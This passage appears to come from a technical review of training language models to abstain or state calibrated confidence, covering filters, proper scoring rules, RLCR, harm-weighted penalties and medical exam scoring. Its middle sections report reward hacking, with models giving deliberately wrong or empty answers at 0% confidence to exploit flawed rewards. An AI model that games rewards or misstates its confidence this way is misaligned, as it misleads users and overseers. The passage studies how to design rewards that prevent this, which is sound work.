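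On the first test set, the filter cut the binary-reward model's right answers from 41.4% to 33.9% and its wrong ones from 18.9% to 7.1%. The filtered model gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the model trained with a penalty of 1. On the harder set, the filter left 16.7% right and 5.8% wrong. When Chen and Li applied the same kind of filter to the penalized models, the binary-reward model still did better, though by a smaller margin on the harder set.

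The 6.5% limit applies to all the questions asked, including those for which the user sees no answer. On the harder set, the user saw answers to 22.5% of the questions and wrong answers to 5.8%, so about a quarter of the visible answers were wrong. A confidence target of 90% is stricter because it applies only to the answers the user sees. Chen and Li's guarantee also holds only on average and only for questions like those used to set the cutoff. When they reused a cutoff from the first set on the harder one, every answer from a smaller model passed, and that model answered 9.8% of all the problems wrong.

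*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared filters with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B. The first filter prompts the untrained model to classify its own answer as true or false, then converts the reply into a probability using 500 questions with known answers. The second filter, the selector, is a copy of the model with a small set of added weights, trained on 8,000 of the model's answers to predict which were right. The table averages results at targets of 65% and 85% on two sets of trivia-style questions. A right answer scores 1 minus the target, a wrong answer scores minus the target, and declining scores 0.

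| Method | TriviaQA: score | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among answered | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target in the prompt, no training | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 |
| Model judges its own answer | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 |
| Always decline | 0 | 0% | | 0 |

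The selector answered more TriviaQA questions than the simpler filter and made fewer errors on them. At the 85% target, the simpler filter released two answers out of 2,000, while the selector released about a fifth and was right on 89% of those. But the selector had learned only from TriviaQA. On NQ-Open, it was right on only 66% of the answers it released at the same target, and declining every question would have scored higher overall. The confidence a filter learns on one kind of question thus transfers poorly to another, which is also RLEC's main weakness.

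The comparison is unfair to reinforcement learning in two ways. First, the selector trained on 2,000 questions, while each reinforcement learning run trained on 504. Second, the reinforcement learning reward was the same as RLEC's with b fixed at 1, the setting under which He and colleagues' model failed to distinguish between targets. The same failure seems to have occurred here. Raising the target from 65% to 85% reduced the share of TriviaQA questions the best variant answered by only 2 points, and a control whose reward ignored the target changed by about as much. Terven and colleagues themselves point out that the target has no effect on the advantages when a group contains no abstentions.

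Noisy grading may also have taught the models to decline too often, because a model that loses points for correct answers learns to withhold them. Terven and colleagues graded by exact match with a list of accepted answers. When they reviewed 150 responses, chosen to cover different grading outcomes, they judged 40 of those marked wrong to be correct. Relabeling the reviewed responses barely changed the selector's lead on TriviaQA. But a large error penalty still needs a more accurate checker than a binary reward does, because at a 90% target, the original penalty gives a correct answer −9 instead of +1 if the checker wrongly rejects it.

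A filter lets the developer change the cutoff without retraining. Because it is added after training, it also can't make the model too cautious to learn to solve problems. But the model itself still guesses, so anyone who runs it without the filter gets the confident answer of 2,500 mg. When the filter blocks an answer, the user gets no dose at all, even if the model's answer was 255 mg.

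## Scoring rules for stated confidence

A model can state its confidence beside every answer, as in "255 mg, 60% sure", instead of withholding doubtful answers. The reader then decides whether that confidence is high enough, so the developer doesn't have to choose a confidence target. But training has to make the stated confidence accurate, and rewarding that accuracy can favor answers the model knows are wrong, because those are among the answers it can judge most accurately.

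### Two scores that favor honest probabilities

A scoring rule turns a stated probability q and an outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong) into a penalty. The rule is proper if stating the true probability p gives the lowest expected penalty, whatever p is.

Glenn Brier proposed the best-known rule in 1950, for checking weather forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between q and the outcome. Its expected value is

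p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the squared term is zero only when q equals p. The Brier score is therefore proper.

The logarithmic score is −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one. As q rises, the expected penalty changes at the rate

−p ÷ q + (1 − p) ÷ (1 − q) = (q − p) ÷ [q(1 − q)]

This is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the penalty is again lowest at q = p.

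Some reasonable-looking penalties fail this test. One is the absolute difference between q and the outcome, rather than the squared difference. Under this penalty, a model with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.42 on average if it writes 70%, but only 0.30 if it writes 100%, so training would push every confidence toward 0 or 100%.

The two proper scores give these penalties, using natural logarithms:

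| Stated confidence | Brier, if wrong | Logarithmic, if wrong | Brier, if right | Logarithmic, if right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores both rank the most confident error last, but they treat near-certainty differently. Raising the stated confidence in a wrong answer from 99% to 99.9% increases the Brier penalty from 0.98 to just under 1, its maximum. The logarithmic penalty rises from 4.6 to 6.9 and has no maximum.

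Neither score depends on how far a wrong answer is from the correct one, and the same is true of certainty-based marking in examinations. A near-miss of 255 mg stated with 60% confidence gets a Brier penalty of 0.36, while an overdose of 2,500 mg stated with 30% confidence gets 0.09.

Statisticians including Leonard Savage (1971) and Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery (2007) worked out the general form of proper scoring rules. That form matters for training because some proper rules do not combine safely with a reward for being right.

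### Correctness minus the Brier score

A scoring rule by itself rewards accurate stated confidence, whether or not the answer is good. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) credits Emir Shuford, Arthur Albert and Edward Massengill (1966) with a scheme that addresses this. It scores the probabilities a respondent gives to several options and adds a fixed bonus if the correct answer is among them.

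Damani and colleagues applied the same idea to language models that reason before answering. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the reward

reward = correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 or 0. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². Substituting the expected Brier score from above gives an expected reward of

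p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

This proves both parts of the theorem. For any answer, the model does best by stating the answer's true chance of being right, p, which earns p² on average. Among honest responses, the one with the highest p earns the most. If 250 mg has a 60% chance of being right and 255 mg has a 30% chance, the average rewards for honest responses are 0.36 and 0.09, so the model should answer 250 mg and say "60%".

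The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question takes two passages to answer. The researchers removed both passages from a third of the questions and one passage from another third. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which avoids the overconfidence that Bereket and Leskovec traced to that step. The table compares the resulting model with one trained with a binary reward, on HotpotQA questions with all their passages and on six other tests of trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. Separation is the probability that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

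| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | HotpotQA: separation | Other tests: accuracy | Other tests: calibration error | Other tests: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Binary reward, plus a second model that predicts correctness | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
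| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about a point and nearly eliminated the calibration error there. On the other tests, the binary reward left calibration worse than before training, while RLCR halved the original error. Separation, or how well stated confidence distinguishes good answers from bad ones, matters as much to a reader as calibration. After training with the binary reward, stated confidence didn't help distinguish them at all.

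An error of 0.21 is still large. On unfamiliar questions, the RLCR model sometimes gave high confidence to mutually exclusive answers, with the total exceeding 100%. Averages can also make a model look better calibrated than it is. The binary-reward model stated 85 to 100% confidence in nearly every answer, so it looked well calibrated on a common-sense test where it happened to be right about 90% of the time.

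RLCR also asks the model to analyze what might be wrong with its answer, but the change in reward contributed more to the gain than this analysis did. On HotpotQA, asking the binary-reward model for the same analysis only reduced its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without the analysis.

A reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for an error left the calibration error at 0.31 when the model later had to answer every question and state a confidence. Such a reward only trains the model to judge whether its confidence is above a single threshold, not to distinguish 60% confidence from 95%.

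The gains were less one-sided in mathematics. Training on 15,000 problems gave 72.7% accuracy with RLCR and 72.9% with the binary reward, and RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The second model achieved the same error with better separation (0.78 against 0.67), but it requires training and running twice as many large models. With Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, RLCR reduced the error only from 0.36 to 0.23.

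RLCR matched the second model's separation in mathematics after a warm-up on 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. But accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, from 50.9% without the warm-up. The model often reached the correct answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one sentence to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

### When a deliberate error pays

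RLCR gives correctness and the Brier score equal weight. A developer who cares more about calibration might double the Brier term, which looks harmless because the doubled score is still proper. The expected reward for an honest attempt then becomes

p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p

With the Brier term doubled, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.12. A model that gives an answer it knows is wrong and writes "0%" gets a reward of 0, because its confidence is perfectly accurate, so it does better by failing on purpose. With a single Brier term, the honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.09 and the deliberate error still gets 0, so the model does better by trying.

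Under the doubled term, a deliberate error is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is below 50%, the same break-even point as under TruthRL's reward. If the deliberate error is "I don't know", the two rewards encourage the same behavior. TruthRL's designers chose the threshold, but a developer who doubles the Brier term may not realize that there is one. The doubled Brier term also doesn't require an honest refusal, because gibberish with a stated confidence of 0% scores just as well.

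Without the correctness term, an honest attempt with probability p of being right earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is below 0 unless the model is certain. On every question, failing deliberately is then at least as good as trying. With correctness plus a logarithmic score of equal weight, failing deliberately is better whenever p is below about 65%.

With the single Brier term, attempting an answer is still worthwhile, but only barely on hard questions. At a 5% chance of being right, an honest attempt earns an expected 0.0025, compared with 0.05 under a binary reward. Halving the weight of the Brier term would raise this to about 0.026. In theory, reporting honest confidence would still be the best strategy, but the penalty for misstating it would be half as large.

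### Which pairs of rewards are safe

Tan and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards of this kind avoid the problem. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. The pair is safe if honesty about confidence always pays best and an honest model never loses expected reward by becoming more likely to be right. For smooth functions, this is true exactly when three conditions hold:

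1. f never falls as c rises.
2. The slope of g is −f′(c) × c ÷ (1 − c), where f′(c) is the slope of f.
3. As c approaches 0, f is at least as large as g.

The proof needs two slopes. If the true chance is p, the expected reward for stating c is p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c). By the second condition, its slope as c changes is

f′(c) × (p − c) ÷ (1 − c)

By the first condition, this is never negative for stated confidences below p and never positive for those above it, so stating p is best. An honest model's expected score is p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p). As p rises, this score changes at the rate f(p) − g(p), because the effects of changing the stated confidence cancel out when the model states p. Since f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases, f(p) ≥ g(p) for every p if f(0) ≥ g(0).

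The conditions are also necessary. If stating p is best for every p, the slope of the expected reward must be zero at p, which gives the second condition. If f starts out below g, an honest model's expected reward on the hardest questions falls as its accuracy improves.

For RLCR, f(c) is 1 − (1 − c)², with slope 2(1 − c). The second condition then requires g to have slope −2c, which g(c) = −c² satisfies. At confidence zero, f and g are both 0, so the third condition holds with equality. If the Brier term has weight k, f(0) is 1 − k and g(0) is still 0, so any weight above 1 is unsafe. The logarithmic score fails at every weight, because its reward for a right answer falls without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero. A developer can still use it safely by giving it a small weight and setting a minimum permitted confidence. An ordinary binary reward passes, since f is always 1 and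 g is always 0, but it doesn't reward the model for stating one confidence rather than another.

Safe rewards also have a simpler interpretation as averages over confidence targets. With a single target t, a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error −t/(1 − t). Now suppose the scorer goes through every target from 0 to 1 and treats a stated confidence c as a decision to answer at each target below c and to abstain at each target above it. If target t has weight w(t), the totals are

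f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt

g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t ÷ (1 − t) dt

At a single target t, the expected score for answering is (p − t)/(1 − t), which is positive when t is below p. A model that states p as its confidence therefore answers at every target where its expected score is positive and abstains where it is negative. Overstating its confidence makes it answer at some targets where it should abstain, and understating makes it abstain at some where it should answer. Becoming more accurate always helps, because a higher p raises the expected score at every target the model answers.

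Every safe pair of rewards has this form, apart from a constant added to each, with the constant for a right answer at least as large as the one for a wrong answer. The weight w(t) is the slope of f at t. Wu and colleagues had already used such averages after their model failed to follow individual targets. The theorem shows that their approach and RLCR belong to the same family. RLCR's weights are 2(1 − t), which puts three-quarters of the total on targets below 50%. Equal weights would give a right answer a reward of c and a wrong one c + log(1 − c), so a wrong answer stated with 99% confidence would receive −3.6.

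### What happened in training

Damani and colleagues tested a reward based on the Brier score alone, starting from a model they had already trained to answer HotpotQA questions. The model's accuracy fell from 63% to zero. It wrote empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which gave it perfect calibration.

They also built a small prediction task to compare the Brier and logarithmic scores. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities, then could either predict the next draw or give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. With RLCR, which uses the Brier score, the model was right 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02. With the logarithmic score instead, it gave the invalid answer almost every time. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy and showed no sign of deliberate errors.

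Tan and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, and graded the test questions by difficulty. They too left out the division by the standard deviation. The table gives accuracy in percent. For "Altered HotpotQA", the researchers removed two passages at random from each question. The other columns cover two collections of mathematics problems.

| Reward | Altered HotpotQA, easy | Altered HotpotQA, hard | Big-Math, hard | DeepMath, hard |
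|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 62.7 | 21.0 | 32.3 | 41.9 |
| Brier score alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness with Brier (RLCR) | 63.2 | 20.3 | 31.2 | 39.8 |
| Correctness with doubled Brier | 53.0 | 9.6 | 31.9 | 0.0 |
| Correctness with logarithmic score | 20.2 | 2.0 | 27.5 | 0.0 |
| Correctness with 0.19 × logarithmic score | 62.7 | 20.9 | 31.4 | 42.6 |
| Equal weight on all targets | 61.1 | 19.2 | 31.7 | 29.2 |

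On altered HotpotQA, doubling the Brier term cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, from 0.210 to 0.096. The theory predicts this pattern because honest attempts at hard questions lose reward. Some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A developer who checks only overall accuracy might miss the damage, since gains on easier questions could hide it.

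The theory is worse at predicting how far the damage spreads. The doubled term barely affected Big-Math, even though the model solved only about a third of the hard problems. This may be because the rule applies to the model's chance of solving each problem, not to the group's average. A group with 32% accuracy may consist mostly of problems that the model nearly always or nearly never solves, and giving up on the ones it nearly never solves would barely lower accuracy.

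On DeepMath, the doubled term reduced accuracy to almost zero even on easy problems, where the binary-reward model solved about half. On many of those problems, an honest attempt must have been worth more reward than giving up. The model probably learned to give up in general before it could tell which problems were worth attempting, much like the models in Chen and Li's experiments that kept writing until they ran out of tokens.

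The logarithmic score did no harm at a weight of 0.19. At that weight, it becomes unsafe only for confidences below 1/203, and the lowest confidence the scoring allowed was 1/202.

The theorem identifies the best behavior but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Equal weights on all targets make a safe reward, yet the model in the last row, which was trained with them, lost 13 points on the hard DeepMath problems and 20 on the easy ones. Tan and colleagues describe the accuracy of the safe rewards as largely similar to that of the binary reward, which is true of most of their results but not of this one. The loss may be partly because, when the model is unlikely to be right, an honest attempt earns only about half as much under equal weights as under RLCR, which already offers very little.

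A developer can also prevent deliberate errors by limiting which parts of a response the confidence reward affects. Damani and colleagues repeated their experiment with the Brier score alone, but used it to train only the analysis and the stated confidence, not the reasoning or the answer. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, and the calibration error fell to 0.08. That is close to RLCR's result on HotpotQA, but on the other tests separation was only 0.57, compared with 0.68 for RLCR.

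### Rules that lean toward caution or boldness

Under any strictly proper rule, a model earns the highest expected reward by stating its true probability of being right. But models misjudge this probability, and rules differ in which errors they penalize more heavily. The table shows how much expected reward a model loses under three safe rules when it has a 70% chance of being right and misstates that chance by 20 points.

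| Rule | States 90% | States 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Equal weight on all targets | 0.130 | 0.047 |

RLCR penalizes overstating and understating confidence equally, because the loss under the Brier score is the squared gap between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right, (q − p)². With equal weights, by contrast, overstating is penalized almost three times as much as understating, so a model that is unsure of its chances does better to state a lower confidence. Tan and colleagues designed the family that includes Overconfidence-4 to penalize understating more.

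Whether overstating or understating confidence adds more loss depends on the ratio w(c)/(1 − c), where c is the stated confidence and w is the weight on each target. As c moves away from p, the loss grows at a rate equal to this ratio times the distance from p. For RLCR the ratio is always 2, so overstating and understating by the same amount add the same loss. With equal weights the ratio is 1/(1 − c), which rises with confidence, so overstating adds more loss. In the overconfident family the ratio falls as confidence rises, so overstating adds less.

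Across several datasets and three small models, rules nearer the cautious end generally produced less overconfident models. Models trained with the binary reward were the most overconfident, and those trained with Overconfidence-1000, an extreme member of the bold family, were only slightly less so. On Big-Math, both RLCR and equal weights gave good calibration. One combination of model and dataset was an exception to the overall pattern, and the researchers attribute this to badly formatted responses.

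The lean itself may not have caused these differences. Overconfidence-1000 penalizes the same two misstatements by only 0.004 and 0.006, so it hardly penalizes any error about confidence. A model that starts out overconfident may stay that way because the penalties are too small to change it. A fairer test would compare rules that lean in opposite directions but impose similar penalties overall.

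### Rewarding the choice instead of a written number

Antunes and colleagues' reward for models that choose from listed options, correctness minus the probability of the chosen option, follows the Brier score because of a short identity. Let π(a) be the probability of option a, and d(a) be 1 if it is right and 0 if not. The model samples an option, earns d(a) − π(a), and training treats that reward as a fixed number. The average update is then

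Σ π(a) × [d(a) − π(a)] × ∇log π(a) = Σ [d(a) − π(a)] × ∇π(a) = −∇ ½ Σ [π(a) − d(a)]²

where ∇ is the direction of steepest increase as the model's parameters change. The first step uses the fact that π(a) × ∇log π(a) equals ∇π(a). The right-hand side is the direction that most quickly lowers half the Brier score, summed over all the options.

For example, suppose that on questions of a certain kind, 250 mg is right 70% of the time and 255 mg the other 30%, and the model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. Choosing 250 mg then earns an average reward of 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and choosing 255 mg earns 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. Training therefore moves probability to 250 mg until the split reaches 70 to 30, where both choices earn 0 on average. With a binary reward, the averages would stay at 0.7 for 250 mg and 0.3 for 255 mg whatever the split, so training would push 250 mg toward 100%.

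*SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) used this reward on a 1.4-billion-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions without writing any text. After 200 steps of ordinary supervised training, the model sampled 32 answers per question and learned only from their rewards. The paper compares it with a copy that was still shown the correct answers during training. Accuracy was almost the same, at 71.7% and 72.0%, and the calibration error was lower with the reward (0.076 against 0.093). But the rewarded model did worse when evidence was missing, giving a firm answer to 21.6% of the questions that could not be answered from the supplied text, compared with 17.5% for the other model.

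Gan and colleagues also did not divide by the standard deviation, because with only two options, dividing would have erased the distances the identity depends on.

A confidence that the model writes beside its answer needs its own proper scoring rule, because the identity doesn't carry over to it. If the reward were correctness minus the written number, the model could earn the most by always writing 0. It can lower that number without changing its answer, whereas in a choice among options, lowering one probability means raising another, and the probabilities also determine which option it picks.

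### Several answers with a confidence for each

A single answer with "50% sure" beside it tells the reader nothing about the other 50%. If the model's second choice is 255 mg, a mistake would be harmless, but if it is 2,500 mg, the reader would want to know. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to list three different answers with a confidence for each. The reward is

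reward = number of right answers in the list − average Brier score of the three confidences

This closely resembles the 1966 scheme. It also more than satisfies the theorem when applied to each answer separately, because each answer can earn a full point while its Brier score counts for only a third.

Suppose the list is 250 mg at 50%, 255 mg at 30% and 2,500 mg at 5%, and 250 mg is right. The squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.0025, so the reward is 1 minus their average, or 0.89. If the correct dose isn't on the list, the reward depends only on how much confidence the model gave its wrong answers, not on how close they are to the correct dose. The list also shows the reader which alternatives the model considered, including an overdose that a single answer would have hidden.

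The table compares this method with ordinary RLCR, which needed three separate responses to produce three answers. The diagnosis questions often have several acceptable answers, and the programming problems have several correct solutions.

| Task | Method | Right answers per set of three | Top answer right | Calibration error of top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | RLCR, three responses | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 |
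| Medical diagnosis | One list of three | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 |
| Altered HotpotQA | RLCR, three responses | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 |
| Altered HotpotQA | One list of three | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 |
| Programming | RLCR, three responses | 0.89 | 27% | 0.53 |
| Programming | One list of three | 1.38 | 48% | 0.37 |

The lists contained more right answers than separate responses did on every task, largely because separate responses often repeated the same answer. Lists were also shorter. In diagnosis, they averaged 510 tokens, compared with 1,378 for three separate responses. The ordinary RLCR model did worse when asked for a list, averaging only 0.49 right diagnoses per list.

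In diagnosis, however, the top answer was right 12 percentage points less often. A right answer earns the same reward wherever it appears in the list, so the reward doesn't specifically train the model to find the best single diagnosis. That could be worse for a patient who reads only the first line, though a doctor choosing which tests to order might prefer the fuller list.

The model's stated confidences were too high on altered HotpotQA, where missing passages left many questions close to unanswerable. The correct answer was in the list only 27% of the time, but the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%. Puri and colleagues attribute this to a habit that training failed to break. The penalty for the habit was small. If each answer has a 9% chance of being right and the model writes 33% beside all three, its expected reward is only about 0.06 lower than if it had written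 9%, whereas finding one more right answer adds a full point.

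## Weighting errors by the harm they cause

Suppose the correct dose is 250 mg, and a model lists 250 mg, 255 mg and 2,500 mg with a confidence for each. The list warns the reader that the model gave some probability to an overdose. But the Brier score penalizes confidence in 2,500 mg no more than the same confidence in 255 mg. To rank the overdose lower, a designer has to assign a number to the harm each error would do if somebody acted on it.

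### When the less likely answer is the better choice

Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) gives the basic rule for using such numbers, which is to choose the answer with the lowest expected harm. An answer's expected harm is the harm it would do in each possible case, multiplied by the probability of that case and added up over all the cases.

Suppose a model reads a smudged prescription and gives a 60% chance that the dose is 2,500 mg and a 40% chance that it is 250 mg. Wrongly giving the patient the larger dose causes 10 units of harm, and wrongly giving the smaller one causes 1.

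| Answer | Chance of being wrong | Cost if wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 mg | 40% | 10 | 4 |
| 250 mg | 60% | 1 | 0.6 |

The less probable answer is the better choice by a wide margin. If p is the probability that the prescription says 2,500 mg, answering 2,500 mg causes an average harm of 10(1 − p), and the other answer causes an average harm of p. The larger dose is therefore the better choice only when p is above 10/11, or about 91%.

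The harm an error causes can also vary from case to case. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank loses the whole amount when it approves a fraudulent card payment and earns 2% when it approves a legitimate one. It gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because that annoys the customer. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 payment if the chance of fraud is above 23%, but a $1,000 payment if the chance is above 4%, even though a payment just over that threshold is very probably legitimate.

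A developer can account for the harm of different errors during training or afterward. Elkan considers the common approach of changing the mix of training examples. To move a method's threshold from 50% to 91%, the developer would include ten times as many examples of the case that is more harmful to miss. Elkan argues that this has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision tree methods, and recommends training on the data as they are, then using the resulting probabilities to choose the answer with the least expected harm.

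The finding about the mix of examples may not extend to language models, whose behavior changes a great deal with the reward. The recommendation still has a practical advantage, because a hospital and a quiz site can apply different error weights to the same probabilities without retraining the model.

### Keeping belief apart from advice

A model trained on the penalties in the table would answer "250 mg" when asked what the prescription says, even though it assigns a higher probability to 2,500 mg. That answer is misleading as a report of what the prescription says, although it is sensible advice about what dose to give until somebody phones the doctor.

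Harm weights can distort stated confidence in the same way. Suppose a developer multiplies the Brier penalty for a wrong answer by a harm weight w and leaves the penalty for a right answer alone. A model that has probability p of being right and states q then has an expected penalty of

p(1 − q)² + w(1 − p)q²

which is lowest at

q = p ÷ [p + w(1 − p)]

With a weight of 10, a model that is 60% sure scores best by writing 13%, and one that is 90% sure scores best by writing 47%, so the weighted score is no longer proper. A reader who sees "13%" can't tell whether the model's confidence is low, or is above 50% but was reported as lower because a wrong answer would be dangerous.

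Multiplying the whole Brier score by w, for right and wrong answers alike, still rewards the model most for stating its true confidence. But if the reward also includes correctness at its usual weight, any w above 1 lets the model earn more on hard questions by answering wrong on purpose, just as doubling the Brier term did. Multiplying the entire reward for a question, including correctness, leaves the model no reason to misstate its confidence or make deliberate errors. This gives questions about drugs more influence on training than questions about film stars, but it can't rank one wrong dose below another.

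The cleaner solution is to ask the model for a belief and a recommendation and score them separately. The model could write that it is 60% confident the prescription says 2,500 mg, and that the patient should get 250 mg until the doctor confirms the dose. A proper scoring rule without harm weights would then train the stated belief, and a score weighted by harm would train the recommendation. Each score has to affect only its own part of the response, or the model could still increase its reward for the recommendation by changing the stated belief to match it.

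### Dangerous answers in medical examinations

Examiners in medicine tried weighting wrong answers by harm decades ago. *Certainty and safe consequence responses provide additional information* (Tweed, Stein and colleagues, 2017) describes several studies from 1987 that looked for "dangerous answers" on certification exams. Mankin, Lloyd and Rovinelli had a panel review the options and labeled an option dangerous if a majority thought it was. Slogoff and Hughes used the same method and found that the number of dangerous answers a candidate gave was proportional to the number of wrong answers, so counting dangerous answers separately added nothing. Webster and colleagues found the same.

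These studies reanalyzed past exams. Nobody had told the candidates that some errors were worse than others, so they had no reason to leave a question blank instead of risking a dangerous guess. The results therefore don't show what would happen under a rule announced in advance.

Tweed and colleagues tested such a rule on 330 fifth-year medical students in New Zealand. Each student answered twenty questions with ten options each. The last option was always to admit not knowing and ask someone or look it up. The students also rated their certainty as low, moderate or high. Clinicians had sorted the wrong options into four levels, from not unsafe to highly unsafe. A student who gave more than two moderately or highly unsafe answers with high certainty would fail, however many other answers were right.

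No student failed under the rule. Of 6,600 answers, 2,569 were wrong but only 30 were highly unsafe, and students were highly certain of just four of those. The four came from different students, one in the top group, and Tweed and colleagues suggest that they could have been keyboard errors. Students avoided the highly unsafe options, which made up 4% of the wrong options available but only 1.2% of the wrong answers students gave.

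In the same study, the odds that a student's wrong answer was unsafe to some degree were 2.2 times as high when the student was highly certain as when certainty was low. For moderately and highly unsafe answers alone, there was no significant difference. A penalty for confident errors would therefore have fallen somewhat more heavily on unsafe answers overall, but there is no sign that it would have singled out the more seriously unsafe ones.

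Harm is hard to measure in an exam because harmful answers are rare. Tweed (2022), in *Assessing decision self-monitoring using item response certainty and safeness*, found across four studies that the safeness of a student's answers was a less reliable measure than either correctness or certainty. According to *Adding to the debate on the numbers of options for MCQs*, the most unsafe options are rarely chosen, so examiners who delete unpopular options tend to remove them. There may also be legal obstacles, since some countries, such as Germany, may not accept any scoring method that takes marks away, according to *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*.

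Examiners therefore had little reason to adopt the practice in written exams, but they have used it more in practical ones. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Domain Critical Errors in a Performance Assessment*, report that licensing bodies were increasingly failing candidates automatically for certain errors. In the year of dental licensing exams they studied, a candidate lost a mark for leaving a cavity in slightly the wrong shape for the filling, because the next step would probably correct it, but failed for drilling so deep that the tooth needed a crown.

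Apart from root canals, for which every error meant failure, candidates failed 31 of 711 procedures. In 22 of those 31, they had enough marks to pass and failed only because of a critical error, so automatic failures mattered much more here than in the New Zealand test. The correlation between the numbers of critical and minor errors was only 0.06 for one type of filling. For another, it was 0.55, which is closer to the pattern from 1987. A low correlation could mean that critical errors reveal a separate weakness, or that examiners recorded them unreliably.

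### Penalties that other points can cancel

In the dental exam, no amount of good work makes up for a critical error. Many other schemes add up positive and negative points, so good work can cancel out harm. *Comparison of electronic versus conventional assessment methods in ophthalmology residents* describes an exam for eye doctors in training that gave 5 points for an absolutely essential choice and took off 5 for a life-threatening one, so one of each added up to zero. The examiners also raised any negative total for a group of questions to zero. A resident who scored −5 on one group and 7 on the next ended up with 7, so the −5 did not lower the total.

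HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, applies additive scoring to language models. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians helped write its rubrics. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, according to the physician's judgment of its importance, and another language model decides which criteria a response meets. The score for a response is

score = points for all the criteria it meets ÷ total of the positive points available

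A response can score below zero, although the average over the whole test can't.

Under the ten-item rubric for the drug question, a polished response that recommended 2,500 mg scored 0.9. Negative points fix that one fault. If the designer adds an item worth −10 for a dangerous dose, the response's score falls to (9 − 10) ÷ 10 = −0.1. But a safe response that covers eight of the other items and gives no dose scores 0.8, even though it doesn't answer the question.

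Under this rubric, the dose itself is worth only 1 point. If every wrong dose the model might give is dangerous, stating a dose raises the expected score only when the model is more than 91% sure, the same threshold as for the smudged prescription. The point for units would lower this threshold a little. Raising the dose item to 10 points would lower it to 50%. A designer therefore has to set the reward for a right dose and the penalty for a dangerous one together, because their ratio determines when the model should state a dose.

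In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train models on medical and science questions. A language model wrote the rubrics and labeled each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A wider range of items improved the trained models, but adding weights or pitfalls made relatively little difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that good pitfalls are hard to generate because the writer has to foresee how a model will fail. Their result casts more doubt on automatically written pitfalls than on harm weights set by experts.

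### Multiplying by severity

OpenAI took a different approach in the safety training it introduced with GPT-5. Earlier models had learned to decide whether a request was acceptable, and then either to comply or to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) instead scores the response itself:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A response that fully follows the content policy gets 1 for safety, a severe violation gets 0, and a minor one gets something in between. Helpfulness includes offering a safe alternative when the model can't do what the user asked.

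Suppose a user asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. With invented scores, four responses might compare like this:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses without explanation | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Lists products to keep apart | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Adds some risky detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
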